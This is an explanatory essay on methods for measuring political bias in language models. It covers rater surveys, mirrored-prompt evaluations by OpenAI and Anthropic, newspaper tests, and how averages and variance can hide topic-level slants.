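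Comparing a model with people can't establish what a neutral answer would be either. The middle of the American electorate in 2022 differs from the middle of the Norwegian parliament on many issues, and both can move after an election while the model stays the same. Agreeing equally often with two parties doesn't prove that a model is neutral, because many bills and court cases have nearly unanimous support. A model could also match the median voter exactly by taking a side on every question, and one that explained both sides and declined to vote would have no position on these scales.

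## User ratings and mirrored prompts

A model that never takes sides can still treat the two sides unequally. Suppose a model always answers a question about raising the minimum wage by presenting both cases and endorsing neither. One user then asks it for a persuasive essay in favour of a rise and gets three paragraphs that draw on several studies. Another user asks for a persuasive essay against a rise and gets five bullet points and a warning that many economists disagree.

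| Request | Stance of the answer | Stance score | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | Neutral | 0 | – |
| Write an essay in favour of raising it | For | -1 | 9 |
| Write an essay against raising it | Against | +1 | 5 |

The stance score averages zero because each essay argues for the side its user requested. But the supporter of a higher minimum wage got much better help, and the stance labels don't show this 4-point gap. Conversely, a model could volunteer that it favours a higher minimum wage and then write two equally good essays.

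Even-handedness means treating opposing sides equally well. Researchers test for it by asking people whether a model's answers look slanted, or by comparing its answers to mirrored prompts, which make the same request from opposite political sides. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) put mirrored questions about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies to several models and found that refusals, length and tone all favoured Biden. In the same study, people who talked with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 moved towards Biden compared with a control group, so unequal treatment may affect voters even when a model never recommends a candidate.

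### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant, the political slant that readers see in an answer. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that some of the questions came from the survey's respondents, whom the researchers had asked what else they would ask a chatbot. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, or 18 each.

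The raters compared two anonymous answers to the same question. They said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored -0.17 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored -0.02.

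These averages don't show how many people saw a slant. If each rating counts as -1, 0 or +1, a score of -0.17 could mean that 17 percent of raters saw a Democratic slant and the rest saw none, or that 58 percent saw a Democratic slant and 41 percent a Republican one. Raters disagree about the direction of the slant only in the second case, so reports need to include the share of raters who gave each answer beside the score.

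Raters saw o3 as slanted towards the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and as unslanted on the other three. They saw Gemini as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three, and not at all on 21. Gemini's overall score was close to zero mainly because most of its answers looked neutral, and partly because slants in opposite directions cancelled out.

According to Harrison, Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. On 18 of the 30 questions, supporters of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This agreement is the study's best evidence, because Democrats have little reason to complain of a slant in their own favour. A single average across both parties would be weaker evidence. If Republicans gave a model -0.10 and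 Democrats gave it +0.10, the average would be zero even though neither group found the model neutral.

An answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that executions leave no second chance. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. An answer from a Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that American states remain divided. Such instructions generally reduced perceived slant, and raters thought the resulting answers were better. Those answers also contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", so raters may have been responding partly to the words themselves. Researchers could test this by adding such words to a one-sided answer and seeing whether its rating improves.

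A later round covered models released by the end of summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) reports that raters now saw the strongest left slant in xAI's Grok, despite Elon Musk's campaign against "woke" AI, and that even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that looked unslanted.

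Perceived slant shows whether users are likely to trust an answer, but not whether the answer is accurate or complete. A rater who has never heard an argument won't notice that it is missing, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who disputes the facts. Hall acknowledges this and says he and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

### OpenAI's slanted prompts

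OpenAI and Anthropic published their own evaluations under political pressure, in October and November 2025 respectively. That July, President Trump had issued an executive order meant to keep "woke" AI out of government, and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that it was unclear how companies could comply.

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural debates. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. On the border with Mexico, for instance, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The mildly conservative prompt is about the biggest costs of an open border, and the emotionally charged conservative one combines a claim that the country is being invaded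 with a question about why the military isn't making the border safer.

GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, graded every answer for OpenAI's five forms of bias and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models' most common faults were stating political opinions as their own, covering one side more fully, and amplifying the user's emotional language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

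Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a score of 0.1 is closer to the best achievable result than it looks. How much closer depends on what those reference answers scored.

Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones in all the model families. Liberal users may sway the models more easily, or the difference may come from the prompts, which are not exact mirror images. In the charged prompts about the border, the liberal user attacks existing spending as racist, while the conservative user proposes using the military, and one prompt may be more provocative than the other.

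OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of answers showed any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including those about cooking and computer code. If 1 percent of answers concerned politics, up to 1 percent of the political ones could be biased.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses mirrored prompts throughout. Its 1,350 pairs combine 150 topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or listing the research behind a position. A pair might consist of a request to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and a request to argue for the Republicans'.

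Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description, explains how each one works:

- For even-handedness, the grader reads both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 0.5. The criteria vary by task. Arguments need comparable evidence and persuasiveness, for example, and stories need comparable creativity.
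- For opposing perspectives, the grader rates each answer's caveats and counterarguments from 1 to 5, where 5 means so much hedging that the position is hard to find. Ratings of 4 and 5 count.
- For refusals, the grader rates how far each answer does what the user asked. Warnings and apologies don't count as refusals if the model still completes the task.

These were the results on the first two measures:

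| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusals were rare, at 9 percent for Llama 4, 5 percent for Opus 4.1, 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero for Grok 4.

A model can do well on a test of even-handedness and still seem politically slanted to raters. Grok 4 passed 96 percent of Anthropic's pairs, while American raters saw Grok as the most left-leaning major model of that summer. Both results make sense if Grok argues equally well for either side on request but tends to take left-wing positions when a user asks an open question. Anthropic's test includes some opinion questions, but most of its prompts ask the model to help with a position the user has chosen.

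Anthropic has continued to test its models for political bias. In its 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says they perform similarly to earlier models on bias and integrity, which suggests no large improvement or decline since the first results.

### What an average over pairs hides

The percentage of even-handed pairs does not show which side a model favours. Llama 4 scored 66 percent, failing about 459 of the 1,350 pairs. Its score would be the same whether the left got the better answer in all of those failed pairs, the right did, or each side did in half of them. A pair can fail only if the grader has identified the better answer, so this information exists. Reporting the share of pairs that favoured each side would show both the amount of unequal treatment and its direction.

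A high average can also hide complete failure on a few topics. Each topic has nine pairs, so a model that favoured one side in every pair on abortion, gun control, immigration, policing and transgender rights would fail only 45 of the 1,350. If it passed the rest, it would score 96.7 percent, higher than either Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that it weighted every pair equally and that a better test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about most.

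The pass mark of 0.5 also hides small differences. Suppose that for every pair, the grader gives a probability of 0.55 to "similarly helpful" and 0.45 to the left-wing answer being better. Every pair passes, so the model scores 100 percent, even though the grader consistently finds a slight advantage for the left.

The caveat score has a similar problem because Anthropic averages the ratings of the two answers in a pair. A model that added counterarguments to every conservative essay and to no liberal one would get the same average as a model that added them to half of each. The even-handedness grader might detect that the conservative essays were less persuasive, but the caveat score alone would not show the difference.

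### When developers grade their own models

Hall objects to both companies' methods because each company uses its own model as the judge. He and his colleagues found that models often rate slant differently than Americans do. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that evaluate their own models, even if the evaluations are accurate.

Anthropic checked its judge, Sonnet 4.5, by having two other models grade a subsample. On even-handedness, Sonnet agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of pairs and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 percent. Human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. But most pairs are even-handed, so graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each passed a random 90 percent of pairs, they would agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was noticeably higher between the two Claude models (0.76) than between Sonnet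 and GPT-5 (0.55).

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair counts as unequal treatment therefore depends on which model grades it.

A developer also chooses the topics, the definition of fairness and the conditions of the test. Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website, which had recently gained guidance on political even-handedness. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. Anthropic discloses this and says the instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect their absence. A fairer comparison would run every model both with and without the same instructions.

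Anthropic's test ranked two competitors above Claude, and the company published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the work with a different judge. But a company can still train its models on the same kinds of prompts. OpenAI says its evaluation is for training models as well as testing them. That may well make the models fairer, but it also makes the score a poorer guide to how they treat requests unlike those in the test. Outsiders could guard against this with a set of prompt pairs that developers never see.

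### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* independently tested six chatbots on 30 political questions and sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers, and even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50 percent.

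With 30 questions, each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 (43 percent left-only) and Grok 4.3 (40 percent) differ by one answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 22 answers, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The large gap still depends on the format. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words at the reading level of a 14-year-old, which leaves little room for two arguments. In a rerun of the same questions, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any style instructions. Claude's share was 38 percent with the Post's instructions, 17 percent without the word limit and 9 percent with no instructions. A language model classified the answers in the rerun, but it matched 178 of the Post's 180 original labels, so the change of judge can't explain much of the difference.

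Some of the questions were lopsided too. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and the test counted "yes" as the right-wing answer, although many Republicans would say no. The rerun then kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of each party's supporters favoured the answer assigned to their side. Left-only answers fell to 16 percent for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude.

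An answer can present both sides and still recommend one of them. On the remaining questions, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-wing arguments, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. The Post's 80 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers in ordinary use, but a fairer test also found that the model leans left.

The Swedish study of writing assistance and the Post's test differ in almost every respect, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the Swedish study, the version of GPT behind ChatGPT wrote mainly neutral texts on most proposals. That study classified the stance of longer texts about Swedish politics, whereas the Post asked Americans' questions, required very short answers and looked for left-wing and right-wing arguments. The Swedish result also counts proposals on which most texts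 were neutral, while the Post's counts single answers. The two GPT versions may not be identical either.

The task alone could account for much of the contrast, because in the rerun GPT-5.5 went from mostly one-sided to mostly two-sided answers while the model, country and labels stayed the same. Measuring the effect of country would require testing the same version of the model on Swedish and American issues, with the same templates and judge.

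Gemini's good result doesn't hold in every format either. The evaluator Vetto tested neutrality in 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages in which another model played a user applying political pressure. Four judge models checked the results against 11 criteria.

| Model | Left-only answers in the Post test | Vetto scenarios passed on one attempt | Passed at least once in three attempts |
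|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% | 39% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% | 43% |

Of these four, Gemini came first in the Post's test and last in Vetto's. It may be good at setting out two sides in a single answer but bad at resisting a persistent user. Anthropic's and the Post's tests can't detect such a weakness because they use only one prompt and one answer at a time.

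### Equal treatment and unequal evidence

All these tests reward balance, but people disagree about whether opposing sides deserve equal treatment when the evidence favours one of them. The Decoder criticises the Post's categories, arguing that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

The argument against equal treatment is strongest in factual disputes. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. If the research strongly favors one side, a model can meet that standard only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one, and either would mislead the user. Balance can also be absurd, as when a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and its response left the judgment to each person.

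Those who favour equal treatment reply that somebody has to decide when a question is settled. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a few employees at one company could make that decision for all of them. Experts are also sometimes wrong, and Hall points out that what people consider a fact today may not be one tomorrow. Evidence alone rarely settles a political question. Someone can accept that human activity warms the climate and still oppose a carbon tax because of its cost to poor households. People who want to reject an argument for good reasons need to see its strongest version, which is why Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise.

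Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible because moderate opinions are political positions too. Hall makes the related point that neutral coverage tends to protect the status quo. He cites the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987 to present contrasting views on controversial subjects. Its critics said it led many stations to avoid those subjects altogether. A company could respond to an even-handedness test in the same way, by making its model equally unhelpful to everyone.

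The two positions conflict less if a test separates facts from values. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question, so a model should report the evidence and its uncertainty. But both sides can reasonably expect equal help on whether the state should execute murderers even if it doesn't deter anyone, because that is a question of values. Timoneda's different targets for abortion and climate change fit this distinction.

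The test's designers must still decide which facts are settled, and they could apply a stricter standard to one side. Mirrored prompts can check for that if they include topics where the evidence conflicts with views common on each side. Climate science conflicts with the views of many American conservatives, and most economists' view that rent control reduces the supply of housing conflicts with those of many progressives. A model that states the consensus firmly on climate but gives equal time to both views on rent control has a political slant. A model that is equally firm on both would fail a test that expected balance on each topic, even though it has no such slant.

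## What a single topic or an overall average hides

A language model can lean left on one topic and right on another. A test of either topic alone would then misrepresent the model, and the average of the two might not match its stance on either topic.

### How far one model's stance can vary

The comparison with American voters by Aldahoul and colleagues shows this variation in the most detail, because the researchers also scored each model separately on the eight topics in the 2022 survey. On each topic, 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 is that of the average strong Republican. A negative number is therefore more liberal than a typical strong Democrat. These are the scores of five models on seven of the topics:

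| Topic | Median voter | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral Large | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | -0.21 | -0.21 | -0.21 | -0.21 | -0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | -0.02 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.46 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | -0.34 | 0.28 | -0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | -0.26 | -0.26 | -0.26 | 0.37 | -0.65 |
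| Policing | 0.43 | -0.52 | -0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Spending | 0.25 | -0.24 | -0.24 | -0.05 | -0.24 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on all seven issues. Mistral Large is also at or to the left of that average on health care, immigration and abortion, but it is close to the average strong Republican on policing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet is slightly to the right of strong Republicans on gun control and to the left of strong Democrats on spending.

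Such conservative stances are exceptions. Across all models and topics, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

The topic scores are also coarse, because each one comes from only four to eight questions. On immigration, which has four, 20 of the 39 models score exactly 0.00 and nine score exactly 0.50, so a single answer may separate the two groups. Mistral Large's conservatism on policing may also depend on which questions the 2022 survey asked. The model scored above zero on both gun control and policing in that survey, but -0.28 in the 2024 survey, which combined the two topics.

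Aldahoul and colleagues used their topic scores to choose models for an experiment in which 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with chatbots. GLM 5 Turbo served as a conservative model on immigration and a liberal one on policing, a difference that an overall score could not show. But only 50 percent of conversations ended on the side that the topic score predicted when the chatbots had no instructions to argue for a side, compared with 60 percent when they did. A score built from one-word survey answers may be a poor guide to how a model discusses the same topic.

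Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, had already found that the same models lean left on some issues and right on others, and they did more to rule out effects of wording. They took 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries and added three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite version of each. They also varied the instructions and the order of the answers, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. They analysed a model's stance only on the statements where it passed all these tests.

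The larger of the six models leaned left on environmental protection, the welfare state and social liberalism, but right on law and order. They did not lean consistently either way on migration or foreign policy. The law-and-order result is the least certain, because the three people who sorted the statements by topic agreed less about that category (kappa 0.58) than about any other.

Ceron and colleagues call a reliable preference on a single policy a political bias, and use the term political worldview only if the preferences also fit together across policies. The models they tested had biases on many policies but no consistent left-wing or right-wing worldview.

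An average along one axis can also hide what the axis measures. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two other quizzes, including SapplyValues, which has separate scales for state authority and cultural progressivism. The models' scores on the Political Compass's social axis barely correlated with the authority scale (0.05) but correlated much more strongly with the progressivism scale (-0.64). A model near the libertarian end may therefore have progressive views on culture and no particular objection to a powerful state.

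Sakhawat and colleagues also summarise a 2024 paper in which Bang and colleagues separated the position a model takes from the way it frames the argument. According to this summary, a model's answers may vary between topics and still be internally coherent.

### OpinionQA's measure of consistency

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reduced this variation to one number. They first found the group of Americans whose answers a model matched best overall, giving each of OpinionQA's 23 broad topics equal weight. They then counted how often the same group was also the best match on a single topic:

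consistency = (number of topics where the best-matching group is the same as overall) / (number of topics)

If a model matches liberals best overall and on 12 of the 23 topics, its consistency is 12/23, or 0.52. Repeating this calculation for traits such as income, education and religion and averaging the results gave the nine models scores from 0.388 to 0.622. Even the most consistent model therefore matched a different group best than it did overall on more than a third of the topics, on average.

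This measure records which group a model matches best, but not by how much. Ada, the small model without human feedback, scored highest, yet its alignment with the five ideological groups ranged only from 0.791 to 0.822. When the alignments are this close, a tiny change in a model's answers can change the best match. The measure also treats a switch from liberals to moderates the same as a switch from liberals to the very conservative. It can show that a model's best match changes between topics, but readers need the topic scores to see whether the change matters.

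### What goes wrong with a single topic

Testing a single topic can give the wrong direction for models' overall lean. In the 2022 results of Aldahoul and colleagues, 20 of the 39 models were to the right of the median voter on gun control and another nine were level with that voter, but all 39 were to the left on government spending. A journalist who tested only gun control could reasonably report that most models lean right or match the public.

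The ranking of models can also reverse from one topic to another. GPT-3.5 Turbo was well to the right of Mistral Large on gun control and far to its left on policing. On health care, these two and 30 other models had the same score, so scores on that topic could hardly be used to rank the models.

When all the models give the same answer, people may largely agree on it too. When Alali and colleagues asked nine models directly about 24 issues, all nine took the same side on 11 of them. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 8, but its results table lists 11.) One of the 11 was whether women should have the same rights as men. Coding "yes" as left-wing would give every model the maximum left score on a question that many conservatives would answer the same way. Comparing the models' answers with those of voters would reveal this problem.

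But agreement among models doesn't prove that an issue is uncontroversial. All nine models also answered that American foreign policy is imperialist and that the Palestinian side is justified in its conflict with Israel, and people disagree strongly about both.

Developers may also train a model much more heavily on a few sensitive topics than on the rest. When Alali and colleagues tested DeepSeek and GPT-5, DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China and GPT-5 opposed it every time. On the other 19 issues, the two models gave the same answer 18 times and disagreed only about the Kuril Islands, which both Russia and Japan claim. The models would therefore look like opposites in a test about China alone and almost identical in a test that left China out. The answers don't show whether deliberate training caused the difference, but either way, DeepSeek's answers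 about China are a poor guide to its answers on other issues.

How firmly a model holds a stance also varies by issue. Alali and colleagues repeated their questions with an argument for the opposite side, with arguments for both sides, and with the question reversed. For 18 issues they also translated the prompts into local languages, though two of the nine models couldn't answer the translated prompts. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept its original stance through all of these changes. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues, while Mistral 7B changed on 19.

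Even closely related questions gave different results. No model changed its answer on whether Palestinians are oppressed, two changed on which side is justified in the conflict, and eight changed on whether Palestinians are entitled to their land. The reversed version of the last question was whether Israelis are entitled to their land, and a model can say yes to both without contradicting itself. Some of the eight changes may therefore come from the test's wording, and a study that used only this question would have made the models look much less stable than they were.

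### Three ways to look moderate

Averaging across many topics avoids relying on one unusual topic, but it can hide very different patterns of answers. A model's score of zero can reflect moderate opinions, more or less random answers, or strong opinions that cancel out. The same is true of a voter's average near the middle, and political scientists have long disagreed about which of these best describes moderate voters.

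Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions don't form a coherent ideology. Aldahoul and colleagues cite his work and later research for an estimate that fewer than 20 percent of voters have ideologically consistent views. According to WelcomeStack's *Voters are not fools*, Converse found that people's policy preferences seem to change at random from one survey to the next, which suggests that many have no firm opinion. The article also credits David Broockman with finding that apparent moderates often combine liberal and conservative views, some of them extreme. Broockman (2015) concluded in *Public Opinion and Political Representation* that researchers should compare voters with politicians one issue at a time instead of summarising each person's ideology.

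In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) defended the simpler view that most moderates really are moderate. They sorted more than 280,000 survey respondents into three types: people whose views fit a single scale from liberal to conservative, people who answer as if at random, and people with genuine views that don't fit the scale. They found that most people who gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers were genuine centrists.

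A single moderate opinion can produce both liberal and conservative answers, which look like a mixture of opinions. A summary on the London School of Economics website (LSE, 2022) gives the example of somebody who wants a higher federal minimum wage, but not as high as $15 an hour. In a survey, that person would support a small rise and oppose a large one, giving one liberal answer and one conservative answer.

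Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, argue that the method finds too many centrists. The method assumes that a person's views fit the scale unless the person answers randomly or belongs to a single group with distinctive views. But people can combine liberal and conservative opinions in many ways, and the method may count those who don't resemble that one group as centrists by default. Broockman and Lauderdale found that this error was large in simulations, and they conclude that it is still unclear whether voters with mixed answers support centrist policies.

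A newer study gives some support to the sceptics. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter, reports that Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and had a language model group the replies. Most people who called themselves moderate fell into left-wing, right-wing, anti-system or affordability-focused groups rather than centrist ones. But people who call themselves moderate may not have survey answers that average out near the middle, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

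It is easier to tell whether mixed answers are random or come from a moderate position when the respondent is a language model, because researchers can ask it as many questions as they like. Repeating a question shows whether the answers are random. Asking about minimum wages of $8, $10, $12 and $15, instead of only $15, shows where the model's support ends, and therefore whether its position is moderate.

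### Equal averages, different models

Suppose three invented models have these stance scores, where -1 is entirely left and +1 entirely right:

| Topic | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | -0.8 | +0.6 | -0.1 |
| Climate | -0.6 | +0.4 | -0.1 |
| Policing | +0.6 | -0.8 | -0.1 |
| Gun control | +0.4 | -0.6 | -0.1 |
| Average | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 |

All three models have the same average, but A and B lean in opposite directions on every topic. The average gap between them on a single topic is 1.2 points, more than half the scale. A user who asks about health care will get left-wing answers from A and right-wing ones from B. Only C is near the average on the topics users ask about.

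Similar averages also hid a difference when Aldahoul and colleagues put ChatGPT users' political questions to other models. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 6 for the original ChatGPT answers. But Grok's answers took a side much more often. Judges called 20 percent of them liberal and 13 percent conservative, compared with 13 and 6.5 percent for ChatGPT. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and the economy.

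One strange topic strongly affected Grok's average. The questions included 66 requests for alternate histories about the Nazis, and the judges labelled 59 percent of Grok's answers to them as conservative. These make up about a third of all its answers labelled conservative, although writing such a story probably doesn't express a conservative position in American politics. Without them, Grok's liberal lead would grow from 7 points to between 9 and 12.

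Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models look moderate because strong liberal and conservative positions offset each other. Their survey results support only part of this. Individual models do take liberal positions on some topics and conservative positions on others, but the conservative positions, which differ from model to model, are far too rare to balance the liberal ones. Every model's overall score was on the Democratic side.

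### Why the variance of the answers adds nothing

Aldahoul and colleagues also tried to measure inconsistency directly. They coded each conservative answer to the 46 survey questions as +1 and each liberal one as -1, then calculated the variance of each model's and each voter's answers, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The models averaged 0.60, almost the same as strong partisans (0.61) and lower than the median voter (about 0.79). The researchers concluded that models are about as ideologically consistent as the most partisan voters.

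But when every answer is +1 or -1, the variance depends entirely on the mean. The variance of any set of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their mean. Here every square is 1, so if m is the mean:

variance = 1 - m²

A variance of 0.60 therefore means that m is either -0.63 or +0.63, with about 82 percent of the answers on one side. A variance of 0.79 means about 73 percent are on one side. The comparison shows that models' answers are more one-sided than the median voter's, which is useful but already clear from the mean. If 82 percent of a model's answers are liberal, its variance is about 0.60 whether the conservative answers all concern policing or are scattered across every topic.

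The measure also counts centrist views as inconsistent. A voter who supports every small rise in the minimum wage and opposes every large one has a coherent opinion, but could give equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers and so get a variance of 1, the highest possible. A fall in this variance means only that the answers became more one-sided, so it is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that instruction tuning makes models more coherent.

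As a second measure, the researchers used the standard error of each ideal point, which is the uncertainty in the estimated position, and counted a smaller error as greater inconsistency. In their type of statistical model, two respondents who answer every question and get the same position also get the same standard error, however different their answers. This measure therefore also mostly reflects position. It can also make a language model that refuses many questions look more consistent, because fewer answers increase the standard error.

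Refusals also affect the variance, and the formula above works only if they are left out. In their comparison of base and tuned models, Aldahoul and colleagues calculated the variance from the questions with a valid answer, but the percentages beside it seem to use a different total. For the base version of Falcon 3, the reported variance of 0.97 fits 17 conservative answers out of 41, while the conservative share of 37 percent fits 17 out of 46. The paper doesn't specify how it treated refusals in the main comparison with voters.

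Whether refusals are left out or counted as zero could change the conclusion for a model that refuses often. Suppose a model gives 24 liberal answers and 8 conservative ones, and refuses 14 times. Leaving out the refusals gives a variance of 0.75, the same as the average weak partisan's. Counting them as zero gives 0.57, which would make the model look more consistent than the average strong partisan.

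### Separating the two kinds of inconsistency

A model can be inconsistent by changing its answer on the same issue, or by taking the left's side on some issues and the right's on others. To tell these apart, researchers need several answers on each issue, for instance from different wordings of the same question. If every issue has the same number of answers, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

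total variance = average variance within issues + variance of the issue averages

The part within issues is large when a model keeps changing sides on the same question. The part between issues is large when the model's stance depends on the subject. These are the results for five invented models that each give ten answers on ten issues:

| Behaviour | Mean | Within issues | Between issues | Total |
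|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left on eight issues, always right on two | -0.6 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Left eight times in ten on every issue | -0.6 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left five times in ten on every issue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left on five issues, always right on five | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two models have the same mean and total variance, so the original measure would give them the same score. But the first is completely predictable once a user knows the issue, while the second is unreliable on every issue. The last three models all have a mean of zero and correspond to the three ways to look moderate. The split distinguishes these three as long as the test allows neutral answers. If the test forces a choice, a neutral model may pick sides at random and look like the fourth model.

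Some variation between issues will appear by chance. If the second model has an 80 percent probability of giving a left answer each time, it won't give exactly eight left answers on every issue, and this adds about 0.06 to the variance between issues. Collecting more answers per issue reduces this chance variation.

The variance between issues also depends on which answers the researchers code as left. If they reversed the coding for the two exceptions in the first row, that model would always score as left, with no variance. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs would look inconsistent on an American left-right scale, even though both views follow from the same principle. High variance between issues is therefore evidence that a model doesn't fit the chosen scale, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's positions are incoherent.

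Models A and B from the earlier table have the same mean and between-topic variance (0.37 for the variance), even though they disagree on every topic. A measure of spread can't show which topics a model leans left or right on, so a study that reports the mean and variance also needs to publish the score for each issue.

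## Choosing issues and estimating uncertainty

A test can label every answer correctly and still give a misleading stance score because of the issues it includes. Designers of voting guides have the same problem. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) simulated 500,000 different sets of 36 statements using a random sample of Belgian voters, and found that different sets favoured different parties. A language model's position relative to the parties could also change with the choice of statements.

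### Where the issues come from

Most issue lists come from one of five sources, and each can slant the list in its own way:

| Source | Whose priorities it reflects | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|
| Survey archives | Pollsters and the organisations that pay them | Long-running disputes; few new issues |
| User conversations | People who use chatbots | Heavy users' interests; few rarely raised issues |
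| Party manifestos | Parties seeking votes | Each party's favourite subjects, especially if its manifesto is long |
| Parliamentary votes | Legislators | Subjects on which parties file many motions; routine business |
| News articles | Journalists and editors | Recent conflicts; the outlet's country and politics |

Survey archives have the advantage that the public has already answered the questions. User conversations, the source for *IssueBench*, better show what chatbot users are likely to encounter. New disputes appear soonest in the news, but the choice of outlet affects which issues are selected. Lim and Röttger took their issues about China from American news, so their list reflects what American journalists find notable about China.

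Parliamentary records don't rely on experts to choose the issues, and they provide far more material. As Chen, Burakowski and colleagues point out, voting guides and political quizzes typically contain only 20 to 65 statements. But a party can file dozens of motions about one dispute, such as where to house asylum seekers. They are closer to one issue than to dozens, and counting them separately gives the party that files the most motions the most influence over which issues are measured.

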